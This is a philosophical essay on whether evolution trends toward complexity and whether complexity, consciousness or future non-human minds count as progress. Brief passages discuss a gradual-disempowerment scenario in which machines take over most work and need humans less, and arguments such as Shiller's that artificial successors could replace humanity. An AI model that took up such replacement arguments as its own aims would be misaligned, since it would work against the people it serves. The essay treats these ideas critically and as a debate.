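Selection often favours less complexity. A parasite that gets food and shelter from its host may no longer need its own eyes, gut or limbs. *Sacculina*, a relative of the barnacles, begins life as a swimming larva with legs, but the adult female is a network of threads inside a crab, with a sac of eggs on the outside. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that infects humans, descends from bacteria with larger genomes and now has about 580,000 base pairs, compared with 4.6 million in a common strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. An even more extreme case is a contagious cancer of dogs, which descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago and now lives as a parasite on other dogs.

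Parasites can become simpler by some measures, such as the number of organs, but not by others. Many have elaborate life cycles involving several hosts, and some have complicated chemical defences against the host's immune system.

By a common estimate, about two-fifths of known animal species are parasites, so leaving them out of a sample could change the result. The 66 groups in Adamowicz and colleagues' fossil series were all free-living, so their evidence covers crustaceans that still have to feed and move for themselves, but not parasitic ones such as *Sacculina*.

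### Evolving a difficult function in software

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues tested how selection builds complexity. They used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Programs received extra time for performing logical operations on numbers, with more time for harder operations. The hardest was "equals", which compares two numbers digit by digit and requires many instructions to work together.

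The researchers ran fifty populations of up to 3,600 programs each, and 23 of them evolved the "equals" function. They then ran fifty more in which only "equals" earned a reward, and none evolved it. The 23 populations had evolved it from simpler functions that were already useful. Some of the mutations involved were harmful when they first appeared, but later steps depended on them.

The experiment is strong evidence that selection can produce a complex function from simple beginnings. It does not show that selection usually does so in nature, because the researchers chose to reward harder operations more. Selection was also strong in Spiegelman's experiment, but it favoured fast copying and made the viral RNA shorter.

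### A proposed law of functional information

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, propose that increasing complexity is a law of nature that applies to stars and minerals as well as living things. In each case, many components can combine in a vast number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and certain ones last longer than others. For example, early stars turned hydrogen and helium into heavier elements, and geological processes have since produced more than 5,900 known minerals on Earth.

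Their measure is functional information, which an earlier group had introduced. Let *E* be how well an arrangement does some job, and *F*(*E*) the fraction of all possible arrangements that do it at least that well. Then

*I*(*E*) = −log₂ *F*(*E*).

An RNA strand of ten bases, each one of four kinds, has 4¹⁰ or 1,048,576 possible sequences. If 1,024 of them speed up some reaction by at least a given amount, the fraction is 1/1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If only one sequence does, the functional information is 20 bits, the maximum for a strand of that length. If every sequence does, it is 0 bits.

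The proposed law is that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. Wong and colleagues count stability alone as a function, so the law covers minerals too. They also recognise selection for novelty, since a system that keeps finding new functions may find new sources of energy.

They admit that nobody can yet calculate functional information for most complex systems. The calculation requires knowing how well every possible arrangement would perform, including those that have never existed. For now, this makes the law very hard to test in the cases that matter most, such as animals or societies.

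The answer also depends on which arrangements one counts. Spiegelman's RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220. Among strands of exactly 220 bases, no sequence can have more than 440 bits, whereas the original could have had up to 9,000. But if one counts every possible strand of up to 4,500 bases, and assumes that only strands of 220 or fewer can copy themselves as fast as the final ones did, the final ones have more than 8,500 bits, because such short strands are so rare among all the possibilities. A defender of the law could use the second count to report an increase, although the molecule had lost 95 per cent of its length.

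A further problem is that the law follows largely from how its terms are defined. If selection favours better performance at some job, and fewer arrangements perform better, functional information must rise whenever selection succeeds. Researchers still have to find out how often selection keeps acting in the same direction and when it runs out of improvements. Wong and colleagues say that evolution can slow or stop when conditions change.

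The biologist Robert Root-Bernstein objected in a 2024 letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that evolution is not driven towards increasing information and complexity. Others have adopted the framework. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* (2025) applies it to entities inside the body, but warns that the word "function" may mislead, especially in the study of disease. A tumour, for example, might become better at persisting without benefiting its host. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a 2026 review, treats the law as describing a real direction in evolution, towards greater integration and eventually cognition. This claim goes well beyond what the formula supports, because a parasite can lose its nervous system and still gain functional information for living inside its host.

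### The complexity of human societies

Human societies have left written records and ruins, which allow a more direct test. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018) used Seshat, a database of the features of past societies, to study 414 societies from thirty regions over the past 10,000 years. They grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money, and found that a single score combining these characteristics accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Large societies also tended to have officials, roads, texts and currency, and these features developed together in very different parts of the world.

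Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since population, territory and the size of the capital are all measures of scale. The close connection between scale and both writing and money is more informative, because neither is a measure of scale. But a single score can hide differences in timing. Jaeweon Shin and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data and found that societies tended to grow in scale first, and that further growth then depended on better ways of handling information, such as writing and money.

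The worst dispute over Seshat concerned religion. In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and others used the database to argue that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that about three-fifths of the entries on such gods were missing, and that the analysis had counted these gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. The conclusion no longer held when the gaps were treated differently, and Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. Edward Slingerland and other historians also criticised the coding, much of which research assistants had done without enough specialist review.

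The retraction does not overturn the 2018 result, which used different variables and estimated missing values instead of treating them as absences. It is a reason for caution about the earliest societies, where records are thinnest and a lack of evidence for writing or officials could mean either that there were none or that the evidence did not survive.

As with animals, the average complexity of human societies could have risen without anything driving it upwards, because humans began in small groups, where complexity was near its minimum and had more room to rise than to fall. In 2022, Turchin and colleagues tested many possible influences on social complexity using data on 373 societies. They found that productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry, best predicted later increases. This is evidence that competition drove part of the trend, at least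 while larger states had an advantage in war.

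## Whether greater complexity is progress

Even a driven trend towards complexity would be progress only if more complex things were better or led to something better. Gould denied that evolution contains any progress, and biologists had been wary of the idea for decades. According to the philosopher Michael Ruse's history *Monad to Man* (1996), which Stewart cites, the founders of modern evolutionary theory agreed in the 1940s to keep direction and progress out of their science. Most of them thought evolution had a direction, but some people had used evolution to rank human races and cultures, and the founders feared that such disputes would damage a young discipline.

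People who do see progress in the trend have offered several ways to get from "more complex" to "better".

### Interdependence and moral concern

The journalist Robert Wright bases his argument on game theory. In Metanexus' *Nonzero*, a summary of his book of that name, he contrasts zero-sum games such as tennis, where one player's gain is the other's loss, with non-zero-sum games, where both can win or both can lose. The three Apollo 13 astronauts played a purely non-zero-sum game in 1970, because they would either all get home or all die. Wright thinks new technology keeps creating chances for mutual benefit over greater distances, and that people build larger institutions to use them. Metanexus' *Multiplying NonZero*, a review of the book, quotes his figures of about 600,000 independent political units in 1500 BC and 193 when he wrote.

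Wright connects complexity to value by arguing that people who need each other have a practical reason to treat each other decently. Greeks of the fifth century BC sometimes enslaved or massacred the citizens of other Greek cities. He argues that they came to regard each other as worthy of better treatment after the Persian threat made their cities depend on one another. Trade has since extended this dependence across the world.

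He acknowledges that a common enemy often creates such bonds, so friendship inside a group has tended to come with hatred of outsiders. He expects shared problems such as climate change to unite people without an enemy, and cites Muzafer Sherif's experiment at a boys' summer camp. Sherif turned two groups against each other through competition, then reconciled them with problems that threatened everyone, such as a failed water supply. The experiment is weak support for a claim about nations. The psychologist Gina Perry reported in 2018 that Sherif had abandoned an earlier version of the study, in which his plan to turn the boys against each other failed.

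Interdependence can also grow without concern for everyone involved. The Atlantic slave trade joined three continents in one economy, and its ships carried off about 12.5 million Africans. The traders needed the captives' labour but not their consent. Wright grants that the powerful can exploit the weak in non-zero-sum games, though he thinks mutual benefit prevails on balance. His mechanism gives people a reason to respect those whose willing cooperation they need, but not those they can coerce or do without.

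According to *The God Test* (2026), a Publishers Weekly review of Wright's recent book on AI, Wright does not equate complexity with progress. He thinks growing interdependence has brought humanity to a point from which life could become much better or much worse. The possible outcomes include a worldwide authoritarian state, which would be a highly complex organisation, although Wright is cautiously optimistic that people can avoid it.

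A larger whole can also work well and still be worse for its members. Stewart expects cooperation to produce a single organisation of the whole planet, in which war would be as unlikely as "your liver attacking your brain". He wants its government to restrict people as little as possible, because their freedom and creativity would help the whole to adapt. A body is an awkward model for that freedom, because a healthy one makes billions of its own cells destroy themselves every day. Cells also seem to have become simpler as the organisms they formed became more complex. McShea found in 2002 that the cells of animals and plants tend to have fewer types of parts than cells that live alone. None of this harms the cells, because they have no welfare, but similar changes could harm people.

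### Complexity and consciousness

Another way to connect complexity with value is through consciousness. In his 1945 lecture *Life and the Planets*, the Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin defined a thing as complex if it has many parts with many close links between them. By this standard, a molecule is more complex than an atom, and a cell is more complex than a molecule. A star, however large, is only a heap of simple parts. Teilhard proposed judging the importance of all things by this scale "in terms of absolute values", so a duckweed plant would rank above a star.

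He gave his reason in *The Phenomenon of Man*, written around 1940. He argued that all matter has an inner side, which he called consciousness in a very wide sense, and that this side is more developed where the outer structure is richer and better organised. "Spiritual perfection" and complexity are therefore two aspects of the same thing. He supported this by comparing consciousness with radioactivity. Physicists could have dismissed radium as an oddity, but it revealed something general about matter, and he thought human consciousness did the same.

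The comparison shows only that an odd case can reveal a general property. Most atoms in ordinary matter are stable, as far as anyone has measured, so even radioactivity is not universal.

The human brain offers a better test of whether complexity and consciousness are linked, but the evidence is mixed. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet the few people born without one are conscious. Teilhard could reply that its circuits are repetitive and less closely linked to each other than those of the cortex. Organisation would then matter much more than the number of parts, so he would need a way to measure organisation that did not already assume which parts of the brain are conscious.

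Even if complexity did bring consciousness, this would not make complexity good. Wright imagines a "Planet X", whose inhabitants talk, make art and watch television but feel nothing. He thinks killing one of them would be no worse than unplugging a computer, so right and wrong depend on consciousness. But he calls this "morally neutral", because a being that can feel joy can also suffer. Teilhard's phrase "spiritual perfection" obscures this problem because it equates more consciousness with better consciousness. A more complex mind may be capable of grief, humiliation and dread that a simpler one could not feel.

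### Following the trend in order to survive

Stewart argues that people should deliberately follow the trend towards larger cooperative wholes, because they want humanity to survive and thrive, and selection will eventually eliminate civilisations that do not follow it. He does not claim that complexity is good in itself, and he counts only the complexity of cooperative organisations that act as units, which excludes ecosystems.

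Philosophers often accuse evolutionary ethics of the naturalistic fallacy, by which Stewart means deriving values from facts alone. His argument does not commit it, because it begins with something people already value. He adds that people want their lives to contribute to something larger, and that if humanity ended without contributing to a continuing process, everything it had done would be meaningless. The last claim is hard to accept, because someone who comforts a dying friend has done something worthwhile even if nothing lasting comes of it.

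Stewart's advice that people should learn to find satisfaction in whatever future evolution requires has a deeper problem. The reason to follow the trend came from what people value now. If following it meant replacing those values, their descendants might survive very well, as Carlsmith's locusts would, but without anything that had made survival worth wanting.

### A record that every observer would see

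Wright, Teilhard and Stewart all rely on life's long record of success. Bostrom is willing to call that record progress, but he disputes the Panglossian view that it gives good grounds for optimism. One of his two objections is that much of the success may have been luck, and that people could not easily tell if it was.

Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of planets where life begins, it dies out before producing anyone who can study its history. The people on the remaining planets would all look back on an unbroken series of successes, from the first cells to themselves. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only those who exist can collect evidence.

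A hopeful alternative to this gloomy hypothesis is that half of all planets with life produce observers. Among a million such planets, observers would evolve on 500,000 if the hopeful hypothesis is true and on 1,000 if the gloomy one is. Either way, every observer would find that life on their own planet had produced observers. If that is the only evidence, it fits both hypotheses equally well, and someone who began with even odds should keep them.

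The example works only if there are enough planets with life that somebody is likely to exist under either hypothesis. Under the gloomy hypothesis, where the success rate is one in a thousand, about 4,600 such planets would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. With only ten, it would be unlikely that anyone existed.

The conclusion also depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Bostrom's calculation fits the self-sampling assumption, which tells people to reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption adds that their existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If every inhabited planet has about the same number of observers, then

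new odds = old odds × (inhabited planets if hopeful / inhabited planets if gloomy).

Here the ratio is 500,000 to 1,000, so even odds become 500 to 1, and the hopeful hypothesis has a probability of about 99.8 per cent. Someone who first gave it a 1 per cent chance would now give it about 83 per cent.

Bostrom rejects the self-indication assumption because it can make people absurdly confident. If two theories of physics fitted all the data, but one implied a trillion times as many observers, a philosopher could declare it a trillion times more probable and tell physicists that an experiment was unnecessary. Defenders answer that the rival self-sampling assumption also has strange results. For instance, it seems to imply that people should expect few future humans, since otherwise they would be surprisingly early in human history. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

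Accepting the self-indication assumption would make it seem more likely that intelligent life evolves easily, but it would also make humanity's future look more dangerous. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies such arguments, pointed out in 2010 that if intelligent life evolves easily, many civilisations should have reached humanity's present stage. None has visibly spread across the galaxy, so something must usually stop them after that stage.

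Evolutionary history can help us avoid part of the selection effect. Wright imagines a visitor who wipes out every flying animal on Earth and watches flight evolve again. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight separately, and humans would probably exist even if bats had never flown. Repeated successes outside our own ancestry are therefore much better evidence that a step is easy than successes within it. Eyes provide this kind of evidence, but human language does not, because as far as anyone knows it evolved only once.

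The timing of intelligence on Earth is another clue to how likely it was to evolve, as the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983. Earth has had life for roughly four billion years and may become too hot for complex life in about another billion. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, its late appearance here would be surprising. It is less surprising if intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, since the few planets that produce it in time could do so at any point. This favours the view that intelligence evolved here by luck, but the inference rests on a single planet.

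### Why past improvement might stop

Bostrom also objects that, even if the rise of intelligent life was almost inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last. Setting aside sudden catastrophes, he asks what would happen if complexity kept increasing. In his scenario of mindless outsourcers, complexity could keep increasing after every conscious being had gone.

Stewart accepts much the same standard for his own theory. He agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper and the writer Nassim Taleb that nobody should extend a historical trend into the future without knowing what caused it and whether that cause will continue. The cause he identified, competition between groups, would not produce a global organisation, because Earth has room for only one, so he thinks people would have to build it deliberately. A badly run global organisation could last a long time before any competitor arrived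 from another planet.

The cause that Wright identifies could also weaken for humans. If machines took over most work, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, they might trade more and more with one another while needing people less. Complexity and mutual benefit would still increase, but increasingly among machines rather than people.

### Good in itself, necessary or merely present

Someone who connects complexity with value might mean that complexity is good in itself, that great goods require it, or only that the two have gone together so far. These claims have different implications for a future that becomes more complex.

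Serious thinkers have defended the idea that complexity is good in itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1981 that a thing has intrinsic value to the extent that it unifies diverse parts, which is close to Teilhard's standard. In 1903, G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and he thought it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. Anyone who agrees accepts that some arrangements of matter are valuable even though no one benefits from them, but Moore's example concerns beauty, and not everything complex is beautiful.

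The malaria parasite has a very complex life cycle. It changes form in the human liver and blood, then again in the gut of a mosquito, and moves to the mosquito's salivary glands, from which it infects the next person. It kills about 600,000 people a year, and most people would be glad to see it eradicated. A defender of Nozick's view can say that its complexity has some value but that the deaths far outweigh it. But few people would feel even slight regret at losing that complexity, or think a simpler parasite that killed as many people would be worse.

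A corporation is a fairer test of whether complexity is good in itself, because it need not harm anyone. Suppose a company with offices in a hundred countries closed, and all its staff and customers were slightly better off elsewhere. If complexity were good in itself, something valuable would still have been lost. Bostrom observes that few people would regret the closure, but that some nationalists think the state is worth human sacrifice for its own sake.

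That reaction assumes that corporations feel nothing. In 1932 Haldane suggested, in a passage Teilhard later quoted, that if the cooperation of cells can produce a mind, the cooperation of humanity might produce a "Great Being". In 2015 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that materialists, who think consciousness is entirely physical, should think the United States is probably conscious. If groups of people can be conscious, closing a company might sometimes matter for its own sake, but because of the company's consciousness rather than its complexity.

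An intricate economy with no conscious members avoids both complications, since nobody in it can suffer or lose a mind. If complexity were good in itself, this economy might be worth more than a village of contented people. Most people would find that hard to believe, although someone who shares Moore's intuition might see some value in the economy.

The claim that great goods require complexity is more plausible. A hen's pleasure in dust-bathing seems good even though its mind is far simpler than a human's, so not every good requires a complex mind. But a hen cannot write a quartet, understand a proof or keep a promise for forty years. If such things are much better than simple pleasure, some of the best lives are possible only for complex minds.

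The philosopher Roger Crisp asks whether one would choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived for 77 years, or that of an oyster that feels very mild pleasure and could live as long as one liked. Suppose each year of Haydn's life were worth a thousand of the oyster's. If value adds up, the oyster's life becomes better after 77,000 years. People who would still choose Haydn must think that some goods are worth more than any amount of mild pleasure, or that extra years of the same thing eventually add almost nothing.

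If great goods require complexity, a future in which minds became very simple would probably be a serious loss, but greater complexity would not guarantee those goods. If complexity has merely accompanied improvement, we can infer nothing about value from its further growth. Even in the past, the two did not always go together. Farming supported larger and more complex societies, but many people in them had worse health than foragers.

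### Whether minds and cooperation come with complexity

An optimist can reply that intelligence, consciousness and cooperation have increased together because each helps the others. Cooperation gives intelligent animals more to remember and predict, and intelligence lets them cooperate in more complicated ways. Consciousness might let a brain combine information from many sources and weigh motives such as hunger and fear against each other. If every capable mind needed consciousness to do this, consciousness would survive competition too.

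Living things support only part of this reply. Cooperation and intelligence can develop separately, since ants with tiny brains cooperate in colonies of millions, while octopuses solve problems well but mostly live alone. Octopuses better support the claim about consciousness. They show signs of feeling pain, such as tending their wounds, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness may have evolved more than once along with flexible behaviour. But researchers infer consciousness partly from that same behaviour, so the octopus case cannot independently prove that the two are connected.

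Experiments on people can test more directly whether awareness does anything. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire taught volunteers to blink at a tone that came before a puff of air to the eye. When the tone continued until the puff, people learnt to blink whether or not they had noticed the connection. When a short gap separated the two, only those who had noticed the connection learnt. This suggests that awareness helps to connect events across time, although other researchers dispute how well such studies measure awareness. The experiment also shows only how human brains make the connection. A simple computer program can store a tone and respond a second later, and few people think it needs experiences to do so.

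Wright cannot give the optimist's reply because of his view of consciousness. He thinks mainstream science implies that experience has no effects, so nerve signals pull a hand away from a hot stove and the pain merely accompanies them. Many scientists and philosophers disagree, but if he is right, natural selection could never have favoured consciousness for being useful. He finds it most plausible that a basic law of nature links consciousness to complex information processing, and he leaves open whether the law would cover all information processing or only the organic kind. Under the broader law, even the outsourcers' economy would have experiences. But if only organic brains can be conscious, switching to machines could end consciousness without changing anyone's behaviour.

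To confirm the functional explanation, researchers would need a well-tested theory of which processes are conscious, and evidence about minds unlike ours. They might select many different artificial systems purely for performance and check whether the best ones repeatedly developed the process the theory identified. If capable systems repeatedly appeared without it and needed no more resources to run, competition would not protect consciousness. A positive result would suggest that future minds would have experiences, but not that those experiences would be good, since pain, like pleasure, might be useful to a capable mind.

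## By what standard alien values count as a loss

Even if competition preserved consciousness and pleasure, future minds might not care about most of what people now value. Imagine ten trillion such minds around a thousand stars. They are healthy, honest and free, and they love mathematics and engineering and keep making discoveries in both. They cooperate well but have no friends. They never joke or make anything simply because it is beautiful, and none of them feels that anything is missing.

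Most people would probably prefer this civilisation to a thousand lifeless stars. Anyone who calls it a loss is comparing it with another possible future, such as a civilisation that enjoyed mathematics just as much but also had friendship, humour and art. Whether the mathematicians' future is worse, and by how much, depends on what it is compared with.

### Present human values

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with our "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.

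He illustrates this by removing one value at a time. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feelings of love and discovery, but not real lovers or real discoveries, might give itself those feelings and do nothing else. If a mind did not value experience, it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure such a mind is possible.

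These omissions are disastrous because each mind controls enormous resources and uses all of them to pursue its remaining values. A person who never got bored would do much less harm. The cases show that losing certain single values would ruin the future, but they don't show that this is true of every value, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it is.

He would also welcome a galactic civilisation whose members looked nothing like us and had aims we could never understand. But he thinks such a civilisation will arise only if somebody who values it works to bring it about. Boredom, for instance, leads people to explore, but an efficient mind would explore only while it expected to gain from the search, and would then repeat the best option it had found. People want novelty for its own sake, and evolution need not have given them that desire.

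Yudkowsky ends by listing what he would want in a future: conscious beings who enjoy varied experiences, care about something besides their own feelings, and learn, discover and choose freely. The mathematicians meet every condition. Someone could add friendship, humour and art to the list, but people disagree about how essential these are. Early Quakers avoided music and the theatre, and hermits have lived without friends, yet few would say their lives contained almost nothing of worth.

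### Attachment to one's own kind

In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, uses "humanity forever" for the view that a great future must stay recognisably human. He contrasts it with the view that a great future must be radically different from the present, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a modest attachment to humanity, arguing that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Enhancement far beyond present human abilities might therefore deprive people of what gives their lives meaning, even if the resulting beings valued their own lives. By this standard, the mathematicians' lives may be good for them, but people still have reason not to become like them, because the change would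 be a loss to humans. Agar's argument has less force if nobody has to give anything up, as when the mathematicians settle empty stars while humans stay at home.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), where he calls humanness "an innately moral quality". He points to the plaster casts of the dead at Pompeii, which show people holding hands and mothers sheltering their children. He thinks these scenes move us because we recognise ourselves in them. He proposes a "Shakespeare Test" of whether any possible future still contains something of what Shakespeare wrote about, and whether its inhabitants could appreciate his work. The mathematicians would fail because they would never have known lovers, friends or fools like those in his plays.

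The test does not reliably identify good societies. German theatres went on performing Shakespeare under the Nazis. Hoel also relies partly on other standards in his examples of bad futures. He fears that genetically designed people would be arrogant and cruel, and that intelligent machines might have no experiences. Both would be serious faults even in a society that passed the test.

Hoel also believes that we cannot make moral judgements about societies very unlike ours. For instance, murder might mean nothing to a digital mind that could make endless copies of itself. But he calls such societies horrors, which is itself a moral judgement. He would do better to say that people may reasonably prefer a future they can understand.

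Attachment can extend beyond our own species. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could give our own lives more meaning. One of his reasons is that human-like lives would continue after we die. How far this applies to the mathematicians depends on how many human qualities a successor needs for its life to count as human-like.

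### Welfare, whoever has it

The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks that attachment to our species is a bias. His *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that if people could make artificial creatures that lived much better lives than humans and used resources more efficiently, humanity should let itself die out to make room for them. Under his proposal, each generation would have fewer children, no one would be killed or coerced, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company.

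Shiller's argument starts from duties to future generations. Most people think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain, even though a different policy would change which couples meet and which children are born. The people who suffer would therefore not have existed under the better policy, so the ruin does not make them worse off. If it is still wrong, the reason must be that we ought not to choose a future with much lower well-being. Shiller sees no good reason to accept this but deny that we should choose a future with much higher well-being, provided the sacrifice for us is fairly small. On this argument, it makes no difference whether those who benefit are human.

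One objection is that imperfection makes life worthwhile, because an achievement means more when failure was possible. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. Another objection is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He expects this to be harder than starting afresh, and human bodies would still need a lot of land and food. Others value humanity for the sake of diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could vary much more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

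Shiller assumes that the successors could fall in love, write novels and appreciate beauty. He is therefore not asking anyone to give way to the friendless mathematicians. Whether he should prefer them to humans depends on what makes a life go well:

| Account of well-being | What makes a life go well | The mathematicians' lives |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedonism** | Pleasant experience | Excellent, if their pleasure is great enough |
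| **Preference satisfaction** | Getting what one wants | Excellent, since they want nothing they lack |
| **Objective list** | Goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, whether or not one wants them | Rich in knowledge but missing other goods |

People who care about welfare impartially, regardless of species, can therefore still disagree completely about whether the mathematicians' future is a loss.

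Shiller's charge of bias is also open to question. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in a 2011 essay that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. Parents would not exchange their child for a happier one, and most people would not call this prejudice. But parents can love their child and still wish other families well. Their example gives weaker support for using resources that could give others much better lives, which is the choice Shiller describes.

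### What we would value after reflection

People sometimes come to value things they once found dull or repellent, so their present values may be a poor guide even to what is valuable for them. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that something is a value if we would want to want it once we were fully acquainted with it. The double "want" matters because an addict may want a drug but wish he did not.

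Bostrom used Lewis's theory in *Transhumanist Values* to argue that people can explore posthuman life without abandoning their values. Someone who has never heard music may not want it, even if they would value it once they heard it. Some posthuman goods might be valuable to us now in the same way, although our minds are too limited to appreciate them. In *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, he asks readers to imagine becoming posthuman through gradual improvements in health, thought and feeling. He concludes that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for a human.

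By this standard, nobody can yet tell whether the mathematicians lack anything important. Their delight in a proof might be so great that someone who knew both lives would happily give up friendship for it. Or perhaps nothing they feel makes up for having no friends.

It is hard to say who could judge, because a person might have to become a mathematician of this kind to know what their life is like, and might lose any interest in friendship in the process. If they then approved of that life, the reason could be the change in their mind rather than anything they had learnt. People who reflected on different experiences, or in a different order, might also reach different conclusions, so there may be no single answer to what "we" would value.

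Moral realists hope for a firmer standard. They think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. In a 2020 survey, about 62 per cent of academic philosophers accepted or leaned towards this view. If realists are right, wiser minds might discover that friendship is a great good and that the mathematicians are missing it, or they might equally discover that friendship was never important and our own values are mistaken.

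In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which is partly quoted in the forum thread *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider whether different minds would come to share the same values after enough reflection. They think agreement among humans but not aliens or AI systems is less likely than either broad agreement among all kinds of mind or almost none, though many people expect it. If only a narrow range of values is correct, shared human nature is not enough to lead everyone to it. Something in the world would have to, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or a quality in good experiences that convinces those who have them that they are good. These would presumably work on other minds too.

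Convergence on a view would not prove it true. Every surviving civilisation might value expansion only because those that didn't had disappeared. Agreement is better evidence when minds with different histories reach it through arguments that each can check, as mathematicians do. Even a correct view might have no effect, since it could be "too alien to be motivating", as a summary of *Convergence and Compromise* puts it.

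### The ancestors' complaint

Hanson gives a reason to distrust our judgement of future minds, whichever of these standards we use. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), he argues that our descendants were always likely to have values very different from ours, even without AI. Human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy, a pace he expects to increase more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. He also thinks most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that followed, had they understood what was coming. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes our fear of AI systems partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

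This suggests an argument from symmetry. Our ancestors would have found us alien and might have called our values a loss, but we think they would have been wrong to prevent us from existing. Since we stand in the same relation to our descendants, we have no better grounds for objecting to them than our ancestors had for objecting to us.

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that being glad of our own values proves very little. Almost everyone is glad not to have been given different values. If we carelessly created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. The winners' approval therefore cannot show that an outcome was good, because the winners of a terrible outcome would approve of it too.

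Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the ancestors would approve after reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but if we could explain to him why it was wrong, he might agree that abolition was an improvement by his own standards. In that case, it would have been a mistake for him to fix Greek values for ever.

This reply depends on how much of the change came about through reasoning. Aristotle reports in his *Politics* that some of his contemporaries already thought slavery unjust because it rested on force, but their argument did not persuade him. More information might have changed his mind. Other changes, such as the rise of farming, seem to have come much more from competition than from argument.

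Hanson's emphasis on such causes weakens his conclusion. If our ancestors would still have been horrified by us after full reflection, the change was a loss by their standard. We could expect a similar loss by our own standard, which gives us a reason to try to prevent it, but not necessarily a right to decide how others will live. Carlsmith accepts the case for prevention but remains uneasy about controlling what future people value, and he insists that we should leave room for moral progress.

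The comparison also overlooks that the mathematicians have lost friendship, humour and art, which survived all the earlier changes in values. Aristotle devoted two of the ten books of his *Nicomachean Ethics* to friendship, Aristophanes' comedies still make audiences laugh, and people travel across the world to see Greek sculpture. An ancient Greek would have found our views on slavery and women strange, but would have recognised our friendships, jokes and art. Past changes in values are therefore only weak evidence that we would come to accept this one.

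### Whether evolution undermines our own standard

People value friendship, at least in part, because ancestors who formed alliances left more descendants. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Our complaint against the mathematicians may therefore seem arbitrary.

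The philosopher Sharon Street developed the point into an argument against moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Realists have to explain why beings with our evolutionary history would have true moral beliefs. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, our values could be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist might answer that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors survive, but Street thinks our values have a simpler explanation. Parents who care for their children have more surviving descendants, whether or not caring for children is good independently of what anyone thinks.

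Street thinks that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them, not that nothing matters. Her argument therefore challenges the claim that the mathematicians have overlooked an objective truth about friendship, but not the claim that their future lacks something we would value after reflection, because that claim never depended on an objective truth. It also gives us no reason to prefer the mathematicians' values, since selection, design or chance would have produced those too.

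Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that Street's argument does not undermine some moral beliefs, including the belief that one being's good matters no more than another's. We would expect evolution to favour concern for relatives and allies, so people probably reached this belief by reasoning. If so, the evolutionary argument counts more against attachment to our own kind than against impartial concern for welfare. But impartial concern also requires an account of what is good for anyone, and evolution easily explains why we think pain is bad. A hedonist can reply that people know pain is bad directly from feeling it. Street would answer that selection also shaped how they respond to that feeling.

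### How far a pleasant future could fall short

If we settled on a standard and found that the mathematicians' lives were good but lacked something, we would still have to ask how much was missing. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that a future can be wonderful by today's standards and still have only a small fraction of the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

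They define that fraction with a gamble. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future has a value of *p* if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is more than 0.5.

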